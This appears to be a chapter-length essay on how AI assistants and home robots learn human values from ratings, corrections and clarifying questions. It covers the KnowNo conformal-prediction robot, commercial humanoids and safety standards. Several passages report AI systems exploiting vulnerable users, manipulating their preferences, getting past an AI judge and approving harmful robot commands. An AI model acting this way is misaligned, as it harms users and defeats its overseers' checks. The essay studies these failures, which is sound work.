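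Adding ordinary safety training helped little in the drug setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those scores would have concluded that the training had worked.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they wrote to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such people exist, but does not measure how many there are. The models were also small by current standards. But the researchers needed only a small minority of exploitable users to produce the bad behaviour, and Anthropic's data suggest that some real users reward answers that harm them.

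One defence is to take ratings from paid strangers about whom the model knows nothing, so that it can't adapt to their individual weaknesses. It could still exploit weaknesses that most people share. Another defence is to hide information about users from the model when it answers, but this makes it less useful. Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, describes a theorem that an assistant that gives everyone the same advice can't help well-meaning people as much as possible without also giving malicious people the most help possible. His example is someone who wants to know how a coworker might try to upset them. A list of tactics would also help a person who wanted to upset a coworker.

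### Assistants that change what people want

OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction addresses the problem of users liking an answer today and regretting it next week. But it also gives an assistant time to change what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), which Russell co-wrote, studies this problem in a model where a person's reward function can change, including through the machine's actions.

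In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first one is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth +100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, a system that shows him five in a row earns −100 + 4 × 100 = 300. A system that considers only the next step would show him nothing, while one that maximises his satisfaction over three or more steps would convert him.

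The system could instead judge everything by what Bob wanted at the start. This would protect him from the conspiracy theories, but if he already believed in them when the system began learning, it would keep supplying them and would not help him change his mind. A therapy chatbot built this way could reinforce the thinking its user wanted to escape.

Banning influence is also not enough. Someone who hates their first piano lessons may be grateful for them years later, and the rewards could be exactly the same as in Bob's case. The two cases differ in how the change came about and whether the person would endorse it on reflection, neither of which appears in the rewards.

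Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for a machine that can influence its user's preferences. Each either allowed influence that people might reasonably object to or was so restrictive that the machine should do nothing in many situations. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved the problem. But a friend usually has limited time and influence, and doesn't test strategies on millions of people to find out which leaves them most satisfied.

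### Asking a dog about Japan

All this feedback depends on people being able to tell, at least eventually, whether the machine did well. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts they could if an AI were deciding how to improve itself. In an article quoted in his slides, he compares asking people about such decisions to asking a dog that has never been abroad whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather eat or go to the park, but even after the move it would understand little of what had happened and nothing about the alternative.

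Russell wants machines to learn people's values much as a good owner learns what a dog likes. The owner would know from years of walks that the dog suffers in hot weather and hates being alone. When choosing a country, they would look for a cool place where someone is usually at home rather than ask the dog to decide.

The reply is good as long as the owner has understood the dog. If they have mistaken its fear of traffic for a dislike of walks, the dog can't correct them when they choose between two cities. It can show afterwards that it is unhappy in Ankara, but not that it would have been happier in Osaka. The owner may also learn nothing from familiar choices about values that matter only somewhere unfamiliar. So inferring values reduces how much feedback the machine needs on each decision, but makes an early misunderstanding more harmful.

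Unlike dogs, people can ask for a proof where one exists, divide a decision into parts they understand, or have a second AI look for flaws. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing some human ratings with written rules and AI oversight. But a second AI needs a standard to judge by, and if it learned that standard from people's ratings, it may share those people's blind spots. The booking assistant also found a way past its AI judge.

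### What a thumbs-up is evidence of

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer enough to press a button. Like an approval of a Dot's request, it says more than that only if the user would have responded differently to a bad one. Suppose that half of all answers serve the user well. With some illustrative rates, Bayes' rule gives:

| Type of answer | Thumbs-up if it serves the user | Thumbs-up if it doesn't | Probability that an answer with a thumbs-up serves the user |
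|---|---|---|---|
| Code that the user has run | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Explanation of an unfamiliar topic | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Decision the user can't judge | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Advice about a quarrel | 70% | 80% | 47% |

In the third row, the rating gives no information about whether the response was good, and in the last, a thumbs-up is weak evidence that it was bad. More ratings of the same kind would only measure these rates more precisely. A company that treats every thumbs-up as a reward in effect assumes that the first row applies everywhere.

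Later regret could help distinguish good advice from bad. Suppose the assistant asks a week later whether the user is glad to have followed its advice about the quarrel. Suppose also that 5% of people regret good advice and 40% regret bad advice. If a user who gave a thumbs-up now regrets the advice, the probability that it was good falls from 47% to 10%. If they don't regret it, the probability rises only to 58%. Regret is therefore stronger evidence that the advice was bad than a lack of regret is that it was good.

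It is weakest for the most stubborn problem Anthropic's study found, which was people who had adopted false beliefs and were still pleased with the conversation. An assistant trained on regret could also reduce that regret by persuading people that they had been right all along, as with Bob. It would be harder for the assistant to influence evidence from outside the conversation, such as whether the booking exists or whether the user cancelled it. After a quarrel, the other person's view would be useful evidence, though an assistant would seldom be entitled to ask for it.

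Companies could also keep some of these signals out of training and use them only to decide whether to release a new version. Training compares enormous numbers of answers to find whatever raises the score. A release decision involves only a few finished models, so it leaves much less room to exploit a flaw in the measure. OpenAI's testers provided such a signal in April 2025, when they said the model felt slightly off.

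## A kitchen robot that asks when it is unsure

A rating or a complaint arrives after the robot has acted, which is too late to prevent damage such as a microwave fire. A robot can instead ask its user before acting, but it needs a rule for when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rule with a mathematical guarantee and tested it on a robot in an office kitchen. The system, KnowNo, ran on PaLM 2, a 2023 Google language model that is long out of date, but the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) still lists the rule among planning methods with formal guarantees.

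The main example is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. A robot that picks the metal bowl could start a fire.

### From an instruction to a question

KnowNo works in four steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the kitchen and the instruction, and proposes four different next actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
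2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. The probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off. These options form the prediction set.
4. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right action is missing.

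The multiple-choice format matters because language models give long sentences lower probabilities than short ones. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the robot asked about every instruction with a vague number, such as "a few blocks". With multiple choice, it asked about 79% of those instructions.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores of unknown quality into sets with a known success rate. Developers collect N example situations, called the calibration set, and label the correct action in each. The error score of an example is 1 minus the score the model gave to the correct action. If the permitted error is ε, the developers take the k-th smallest error score, where

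k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 99 examples and a permitted error of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Say the 90th smallest error score is 0.85. The cut-off is then 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. With some invented scores, the robot would treat a vague and a clear instruction as follows:

| Option | Score for "the bowl" | Score for "the plastic bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.50 | 0.91 |
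| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Put the plastic bowl in the drawer | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Put the plastic bowl on the stove | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Options that reach 0.15 | 2, so it asks | 1, so it acts |

The proof uses a combined ranking of the error scores from the 99 examples and the new situation. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It has a 90% probability of taking one of the first 90, and in that case the correct action is in the set.

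This argument doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate. With a worse model, the robot asks more questions but doesn't fail more often. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. It still reached the target, but the robot would have asked in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM 2.

The 90% rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. With 99 examples, the true rate for a particular set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label, and tightened the cut-off so the target would hold for 99% of such sets.

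Tasks with several steps need another adjustment, because the risks at each step add up. Ren and colleagues gave each calibration task the error score of its worst step, so the guarantee applies to the whole task.

### How often it asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two kinds of real robot. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, though it knew only some of them. In the office kitchen, a robot on wheels fetched things, put them in drawers or threw them away. They compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked and with a simpler rule, which adds options in order of score until their total score passes a fixed level. They adjusted the simpler rule to choose the right action as often as KnowNo.

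| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking clearly helped, and KnowNo needed fewer questions than the simpler rule. But two questions for every three tasks is a lot. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous instructions, so a real household might hear fewer. For comparison, *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 11% for the share of conversation made up of clarifications when people follow instructions.

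Ivanova and colleagues also wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, one clear and one ambiguous, such as pouring coffee into "a ceramic mug" or "a mug". They think a good robot should always ask about preferences but seldom about common sense, such as whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. KnowNo did badly on these instructions, as did two related methods, including one from *LBAP* (2024) that also estimates whether each action is feasible. The tests used old language models, from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3, and newer ones would probably do better. But conformal prediction controls only how often the right action is in the set, so a robot can meet its target while asking many unnecessary questions.

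In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of its tasks, well below the 85% target. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns only the choice of action. The robot chose correctly 87% of the time but carried out its chosen action only about 86% of the time, and multiplying the two rates gives about 75%.

The robot is therefore guaranteed to settle on the right action in at least 1 − ε of situations, on average, if those situations come from the same source as the calibration examples and the person always answers correctly.

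### Disasters within the permitted error

A robot with a permitted error of 10% may get 100 out of 1,000 requests wrong, and all these failures count equally toward the limit. In some of them, the person sees a list without the right action and stops the robot, which is only annoying. In the others, a single wrong action passes the cut-off and the robot performs it without asking. It might bring the wrong drink 99 times and microwave the metal bowl once.

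The failures can also cluster in one kind of task. If 2% of requests involve the microwave, the robot could get all of them wrong and still reach 90% by getting 92% of the others right. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) similarly criticizes the whole field for prioritizing how often the set contains the right answer over how much people lose from bad decisions.

Lowering the permitted error would help, but the robot would soon ask unnecessary questions. With the 99 examples above, a permitted error of 1% means using the largest error score. If that score is 0.98, the cut-off falls to 0.02, and the robot asks even when the user has said "the plastic bowl".

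Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, measured this cost on a small language model that they had trained to produce smaller prediction sets. It planned missions in a simple grid world, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key:

| Target | Missions planned correctly | Steps at which it asked | Missions finished without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
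| 90% | 97.6% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 99.0% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

From the first row to the last, failures fell from 3% to 1%, but the robot asked 13 times as often. The special training did reduce how often the robot asked. At the 95% target, the same model asked at 12.7% of steps with ordinary training and at every step without any training.

Even 99% is not very safe for a robot that handles dozens of requests a day. For physical safety near people, *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses sets calibrated to 99.99%. By the formula for k, this level requires at least 9,999 examples. Labelling them at KnowNo's rate would take about 37 hours, which a company could easily manage. But the worst of the 9,999 examples would then determine the cut-off, and the robot would probably ask about nearly everything.

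It seems better to treat dangerous actions separately. Ivanova and colleagues mention a 2024 refinement of KnowNo by Lidard and colleagues that accounts for the risk of each uncertain action. A maker could also program the robot to ask every time before it uses the microwave or the oven. This would protect the cat from the oven, and it adds few questions if people rarely request these actions. But someone has to think of the dangerous actions in advance, and a list of appliances would not stop the robot from feeding the cat onions.

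### Homes unlike the calibration homes

The ranking argument fails if the new situation comes from a different source. For example, a family might call its casserole dish "the bowl". The model might then give the correct action a score of 0.05 and picking up an ordinary bowl 0.90. Only the ordinary bowl reaches the cut-off, so the robot picks it up without asking. The robot can be wrong about this family's requests far more than 10% of the time, and no one could tell from the scores.

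In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) propose a way for robots and vehicles that move among others to adapt to changed conditions. Their method is to measure the change, for example in traffic density, generate artificial data for the new conditions and calibrate on that data. This works if a few measurable quantities capture the change, which seems unlikely for a family's vocabulary and habits.

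New surroundings don't always cause failures. Wang and colleagues tested their model on 80 missions among toy cars, traffic cones and fire hydrants, using the cut-off from the original grid world. It planned 98.1% of them correctly and asked at only 6% of steps. But the missions were the same four kinds as before, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applied.

Ren and colleagues suggested that a robot could collect its calibration examples in the user's own home. This would restore the guarantee for that home as long as the family's habits stayed the same. But the family would have to explain what they meant by each of at least 99 requests before the robot could rely on its cut-off.

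### Users who give the wrong answer

KnowNo's robot asked for help in 67% of the kitchen tasks. If the user chose the wrong option 5% of the time, the rate of right plans could fall by as much as 3.4 percentage points from 87%, which would put it below the 85% target. Setting a stricter error limit wouldn't solve this, because the robot would ask more questions and the user could get any of them wrong. If it asked about every task, it could do no better than its user, who is right 95% of the time. The off-switch game led to the same conclusion, that asking is worthwhile only if the owner judges well enough.

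Mistakes during calibration are harder to notice. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) points out that if the labels contain errors, the guarantee holds only for the faulty labels. If the family wrongly believes its plastic bowl is safe in the microwave, the robot can melt the bowl and still meet its target.

The robot can reduce mistakes by asking twice and acting only if the answers match. If there are two options and slips are independent, it would act on a wrong answer about 0.25% of the time instead of 5%. This at least doubles the number of questions, and it doesn't help when someone believes the metal bowl is safe, because they will say so twice.

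Developers could also choose which options the robot offers based on the mistakes people make. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) tests such a method on simulated experts who classify things. The less accurate the expert, the less often the method offered both the right answer and the one most often confused with it. A robot that did this would give a forgetful user fewer chances to choose wrongly, but it would make more of the decision itself.

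### Asking for a demonstration

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it decides to do. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then judges which results, if any, match the instruction. If exactly one option passes the cut-off, the robot acts, and if several pass, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, the robot asks the person to take control of the arm and correct the movement, then trains on the correction.

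The vision-language model was often overconfident. When the instruction was to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, and every movement led to the right-hand hole, its answer left out the possibility that the user was left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore had the model first list what the user might mean and how likely each meaning was. The resulting sets were more accurate, and the robot asked fewer unnecessary questions.

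In a test where a real robot arm put a cup into one of two bins, people had to intervene for about 6% of the robot's steps, counting each question as one step. The figure was 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help because several copies of its control program gave conflicting outputs. Answering a spoken question is also much less work than steering an arm, so it makes sense for the robot to ask for a demonstration only when words won't help.

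The newest successor, *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026), calibrates on completed tasks, so its guarantee covers clumsy movements as well as bad plans. The developers try ten cut-offs, count the failures with each, and accept a cut-off only if a robot failing at the maximum permitted rate would be very unlikely to fail so few times. If the permitted rate is 10%, even 50 runs without a failure are not quite enough, because a robot that fails 10% of the time would still have a 0.52% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of doing this, and the limit is 0.5%.

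In simulation, a robot control model called π0-FAST completed 62.8% of tasks alone and 72.0% when an expert supplied 49% of the decisions. The same amount of help at random moments raised success only to 65.5%, so the system chose well when to ask. The expert was another trained program, however, and few people would want to steer a robot half the time. Across three control models and four sets of tasks, the system reached its target in 11 of 12 cases, but the targets were modest, as low as 35% for the longest tasks.

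This system stores the expert's corrections and uses them in similar situations, whereas KnowNo has no step for learning from the answers. Over several rounds, it succeeded more often and asked less. But each addition to its memory changes how the robot behaves, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old cut-off, and the developers have to calibrate again on fresh tasks. With their usual 200 tasks and ten cut-offs, each update requires 2,000 complete runs. A simulator can do these automatically. The makers of robots now on sale could do them in a laboratory, but the resulting guarantee wouldn't cover customers' kitchens.

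## Robots sold for the home and what they learn from their owners

Very few homes have a general-purpose robot yet. Robot vacuum cleaners have been common for years, but they do one job. Several companies now sell, or take deposits for, robots meant to do many chores, and most of these robots are humanoid. Russell expected their makers to have strong reasons to teach them what people value, but so far the makers have put most of their effort into teaching them to handle objects.

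### Preorders and deliveries

The best-known home humanoid is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). 1X took 10,000 preorders within five days of opening them in October 2025, according to its *NEO Factory* (2026). This shows curiosity more than demand, because buyers put down only $200 each (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*), or $2 million in total for robots priced at $200 million.

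By the end of April 2026, 1X had started full production in California but was giving priority to its own employees, who tested the robots at home. It promised to ship the first NEOs to customers before the end of the year. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called the robot "upcoming".

Early customers will also get a lot of human help. According to The Robot Report, 1X says NEO can open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night from the first day. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely, which also provides training data. In October 2026, Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* still described NEO as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

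Operators are expensive, so 1X has a strong commercial reason to teach NEO to do chores alone. If 10,000 robots each needed two hours of help a week, the company would have to pay for 20,000 hours of work a week, or about 500 full-time workers.

Other companies have mostly made announcements. Figure AI presented its Figure 03 as a home robot in October 2025, and eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year* reports that the company doubled its production and deliveries three months in a row, but the count doesn't separate homes from factories. Sunday Robotics announced in November 2025 that it would test its wheeled robot, Memo, in 50 homes from late 2026. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla expects to deliver Optimus to outside customers around the end of 2027, starting with industrial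 jobs. In late November, *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut* (Poultney, 2026) reported that the Chinese carmaker Xpeng expects its Iron robot to reach homes in one to two years.

Some cheaper options are available on a small scale. The San Francisco start-up Nori sells its A3 for $1,688 and planned a second batch of 100 for the autumn (Ghoshal, 2026, *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*). Owners can customise it and teach it tasks. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home for €26* (2026) describes a company that charges by the hour for a humanoid cleaner and has a waiting list. A visiting robot has even less opportunity to learn what a family cares about than one kept in the home.

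Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research estimate cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. eWeek puts the total for 2025 at about 13,000, most of them Chinese. But theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026.

### Demonstrations, corrections and practice

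A policy is the program that turns what a robot observes into its next movement. In most of these robots, it is a neural network that takes in camera images, joint positions and often an instruction in words. Makers train it in roughly three stages.

The first is demonstration. A person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records what the cameras saw and how the arms moved. A neural network then learns to predict the person's movements from the images, which is called imitation learning. Sunday Robotics doesn't use a robot at this stage, and instead records people doing chores in gloves shaped like Memo's hands. Imitation has the same weakness here as it did with the simulated builders in Minecraft. Small mistakes take the robot into situations nobody demonstrated, where it makes larger ones.

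Corrections help with this. The robot works by itself until it makes a mistake, and then an operator takes over and corrects it. The recordings therefore include the robot's mistakes and how to recover from them.

In the third stage, practice, the robot attempts a task many times, and people record which attempts succeeded. Training then makes the movements that led to success more common. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) combined all three stages in a model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. In the experiments, it controlled two arms mounted in a fixed position, with three cameras.

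Its reward function is very simple:

- −1 for every time step before the end of the attempt
- 0 at the end if the attempt succeeded
- −C at the end if it failed, where C is a large number

A second network estimates how much reward is still to come. Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and should finish in 40 more steps, so the estimate is −40. It spends 5 steps flattening a sleeve, after which it should need only 30 more. It has done better than expected by −5 − 30 + 40 = 5 steps, a difference called the advantage. If it had spent those 5 steps crumpling the collar and then needed 50 more, the advantage would have been −5 − 50 + 40 = −15.

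Each movement gets the label "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" if not. The policy learns from both kinds and takes the label as an input. While the robot is working, the program supplies the label "positive", so the policy produces the sort of movement that previously went better than expected. Operators' corrections always count as positive, which assumes, as Amin and colleagues acknowledge, that the operators are always right.

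The researchers compared the final model with one that had only learned each task from demonstrations:

| Task | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked within 200 seconds | 50% more successes per hour, over 90% of attempts successful |
| Button-up shirt | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | More than twice as many successes per hour, but under 90% of attempts successful |
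| Double espresso | Served within 200 seconds, with nothing spilled or dropped | More than twice as many per hour, over 90% successful |
| Cardboard box | Built, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | Twice as many per hour, about 90% successful at folding and labelling |

The failure rate on the button-up shirt and the espresso also fell by about half, but most of the gain in output probably came from speed. If failures dropped from 20% to 10%, for example, successes would rise only from 80% to 90%, and the robot would still have to work about 1.8 times as fast to double its output.

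The model also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. A few years earlier, robots had trouble folding a single towel. But the model still depended on people to score its attempts, step in when things went wrong and reset the scene after each attempt.

Later systems aim to need less training for each task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents Physical Intelligence's next model as a "steerable" generalist. NEO's January 2026 update uses a model trained on internet video and then on robot recordings. 1X (2026) says this lets the robot attempt tasks with objects it has never encountered. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to exploit errors in such a learned world model.

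Tesla collects data from its fleet of cars but has no such fleet of robots, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. This could be a good way to learn to load a dishwasher, but nobody lives in the academy, so the robots cannot learn there what a particular owner values, such as a mug from a late grandmother.

### Tidying around a half-built model

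One π∗0.6 experiment shows how little a family could teach a robot by this method alone. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, always starting with the shirt flat in a position that had caused mistakes. After two rounds of practice, it succeeded 97% of the time.

The two rounds took 1,200 attempts, or up to 67 hours of folding at the limit of 200 seconds each. Amin and colleagues reasonably call this relatively little data for removing a fault, but it is a lot for telling a robot how you like your shirts. The researchers also decided themselves that the collar should face up and wrote that into the definition of success, so the robot didn't discover anyone's preference. If a robot is steerable enough, its owner could tell it which way the collar should go, and practice would only have to make it good at following such requests.

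Many things people care about are harder to request because people don't think of them until something goes wrong. Suppose a parent asks a home robot to tidy the living room. A child has left a half-built toy-brick spaceship on the carpet, surrounded by careful piles of loose bricks, and means to finish it after school. The robot could sweep everything into the toy box, or slide the spaceship and the piles onto a tray and put it on a shelf.

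| Feedback | What it could teach the robot | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| An operator demonstrates tidying | How to pick up bricks without dropping them | That this spaceship is unfinished and the piles are part of the work |
| The parent stops the robot's arm | That something about this movement was wrong | Whether the problem was the spaceship, the piles or a nearby lamp |
| Someone scores the finished room | How to clear a floor quickly | What the child finds on coming home |

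A remote operator who has never met the family may well put toys left on the carpet into the toy box. Even an operator who recognises a half-built spaceship among them and moves it to a shelf records only the movement, not the reason for it. The robot could learn to put large toys on shelves and still sweep up a small, half-finished one.

The parent's correction gives more information about this particular room, but it fits several explanations. The Minecraft assistant could learn the height of every wall from a single broken block because it kept probabilities for what the finished house would look like. A policy trained to repeat good movements doesn't explicitly estimate what the family wants. It may need many corrections, in rooms with and without unfinished toys, before it treats the two kinds of room differently.

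Practice could make the problem worse. Suppose sweeping takes 100 steps and using the tray takes 160. If a clear floor counts as success, sweeping earns a reward of −100 and using the tray earns −160, so a robot that maximised its reward would sweep, breaking up the spaceship to save time.

The fault is in the scoring, and it might be easy to fix. Suppose C is 1,000 and the person scoring marks a ruined spaceship as a failure with probability q. Sweeping then earns −100 − 1,000q on average, which is worse than −160 when q is above 6%. Even a scorer who usually overlooked the spaceship could therefore teach the robot to save it. But a scorer who sees only a photograph of a clean carpet, or whose instructions mention only the floor, will never mark the ruined spaceship as a failure. The child's reaction comes hours after the attempt has ended and doesn't affect the reward.

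Skills and values partly overlap. Operators who put cups down gently are also demonstrating that cups shouldn't break, and thousands of hours of such recordings include many examples of ordinary care. Amin and colleagues counted spilled coffee as a failure, which is a small value judgement. A robot may also use a language model to plan its work, and language models are trained on many descriptions of children and their toys. Such a robot might recognise the spaceship, or at least ask before touching it.

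### Tests of household judgement

Researchers have begun to test whether the models that plan robots' actions have this sort of common sense. In 2025, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. Semantic safety concerns dangers that a robot can recognise only if it understands what things are. For example, a robot that only avoids collisions could still put a plastic box on a hot stove.

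Sermanet and colleagues generated dangerous or undesirable situations from images of real places and from hospitals' injury reports, and tested whether models judged them as people did. They also had AI write "constitutions", lists of rules for robots to follow, and revise the rules when specific cases turned out badly. A model using the best constitution agreed with people 84.3% of the time, more often than when it used rules written by people or no rules. The benchmark concentrates on situations where something could go wrong, so the 16% disagreement isn't an estimate of how often a home robot would misjudge its actions. DeepMind released a second version of the benchmark, with video questions, in September 2025.

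Injury reports are a good source because they describe real accidents, including ones a programmer would never think of. They don't cover cases like the toy spaceship, because breaking a toy doesn't send anyone to hospital. Agreement with most people's judgement is also the wrong measure where families differ. A model could score 100% and still lack the information that the old newspapers by the door in a particular house are someone's research.

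In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt, Azeem and colleagues asked several chatbots what a robot should do in everyday situations, sometimes with details about the people involved, such as their religion or disability. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Models accepted instructions to take away someone's wheelchair or cane, and some accepted brandishing a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers. One proposed that a robot show disgust towards people because of their religion.

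No robot moved in these tests. The chatbots date from 2023 and 2024, so today's models would very likely refuse many of the same commands. Still, the wheelchair example shows a limit of learning by practice. Fetching a chair and taking away a wheelchair may require nearly the same movements, and practising one makes a robot better at the other. But lifting chairs can't teach a robot what people who rely on mobility aids told the researchers, that losing one would be like having a leg broken.

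Both studies tested judgement separately from action. Andon Labs tested the two together in Butter-Bench (2025), where language models controlled a simple wheeled robot in an office and attempted parts of an errand, such as finding the butter and delivering it. The best models completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the robot under similar conditions completed 95%. The models did worst at planning routes with several steps and at social understanding. Language models in late 2026 are much more capable, so the gap has probably narrowed. Still, a model that answers written questions about good manners correctly can fail to apply them when it controls a robot, for example by driving off before the person has taken the butter.

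### What the safety standard covers

The main international safety standard for home robots is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2014. It covers three types of personal-care robot: mobile servants, which fetch and carry things; physical assistants, which support a person's movements; and carriers, which transport people. NEO would be a mobile servant. The standard excludes toys, medical devices, military robots, flying robots and anything faster than 20 km/h.

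A maker that follows ISO 13482 first lists the ways its robot could hurt someone, such as battery fires, sharp edges, trapped fingers, collisions, falling over and navigation errors. The maker then estimates each risk and reduces it, preferably by changing the design. If that isn't enough, it adds protective measures such as speed limits and emergency stops, then warns the user about any remaining risk. A maker could use evidence such as a proof of the robot's stopping distance.

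Cutting the power makes most machines safe, but a humanoid on two legs has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. If someone presses the emergency stop while the robot is leaning over a toddler, it may fall on the child. Makers can reduce this danger by building light, soft robots, as 1X has done, or by using wheels instead of legs.

ISO 13482 mainly covers injuries to people, but it extends to pets and property where appropriate, so it offers some protection to the cat in Russell's example. It also requires makers to keep the risk from a robot's wrong decisions at an acceptable level. But it includes no test of whether a robot understands what matters to a household, and an engineer listing hazards would have no reason to include the loss of a half-built spaceship. The standard also doesn't settle who may watch through the robot's cameras or whose instructions the robot should follow.

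The standard also predates robots that run on large neural networks and gain new abilities after being sold. 1X promises that NEO will learn to do more with every software update. If an update doesn't change the limits on speed and force, the earlier evidence about collisions still applies. But if a robot bought to fold towels learns to use the oven, it brings new hazards into the home, and the maker would have to assess the risks again.

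### Cameras and family disagreements

A robot can learn what a household cares about only from what the family lets it observe. 1X lets owners set zones that NEO will not enter, and NEO can blur the faces of people around it. These precautions are sensible when a stranger may be operating the robot. Mielnik reports that remote control has raised doubts about customers' privacy. But if the parents put the child's bedroom off limits, NEO will never see how long the child spends on each spaceship. If faces are blurred in the training recordings, it will be harder to tell whether a parent or a child stopped the robot's arm.

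This affects how a robot learns values more than how it learns skills. A towel folds the same way in every house, so 1X can use recordings from its employees' homes or a laboratory to teach NEO to fold one. But a robot may have to witness arguments, illnesses and bad habits to learn which possessions are precious and to whom.

On the other hand, the company has less need to collect this kind of information centrally. One family's feelings about a spaceship are of little use to other families, so the robot could store them itself. NEO has a powerful onboard computer that runs much of its AI without a remote data centre. Storing preferences there would keep them private from the company, but not necessarily from other members of the family. A teenager, for example, might not want a parent to be able to ask the robot what it has noticed.

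Family members also want different things. Suppose that a clear floor is worth 3 to the parent. The child loses 10 if the spaceship is wrecked and 1 if the robot moves it to a shelf:

| Action | Parent | Child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep everything into the box | +3 | −10 | −7 |
| Move the spaceship on a tray | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Leave it on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot gives the parent and child equal weight, it should use the tray. If it learns only from the parent, sweeping and using the tray look equally good, except that sweeping is quicker. More feedback from the parent wouldn't help unless the parent happened to mention the child.

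The numbers also can't be compared directly, since nobody can measure a parent's satisfaction and a child's disappointment on the same scale. Someone has to decide how much each person's wishes count. The maker could do so for every home it sells to, or it could let the buyer decide, in which case the buyer may put their own wishes first. Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) describes a company that promises each customer a robot that "will always be loyal to you", a promise that mainly benefits the buyer when several people share the home.

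## Whether failures cost the makers: Cruise, Waymo and OpenAI

Russell expected makers to suffer commercially if their robots got a family's values badly wrong, and thought a single robot cooking a family's cat could end the domestic robot industry. Too few homes have capable robots to test this directly. Driverless taxis are the closest precedent, since companies already run thousands of them on public roads. They have injured people, and one killed a well-known cat in 2025.

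### The end of Cruise

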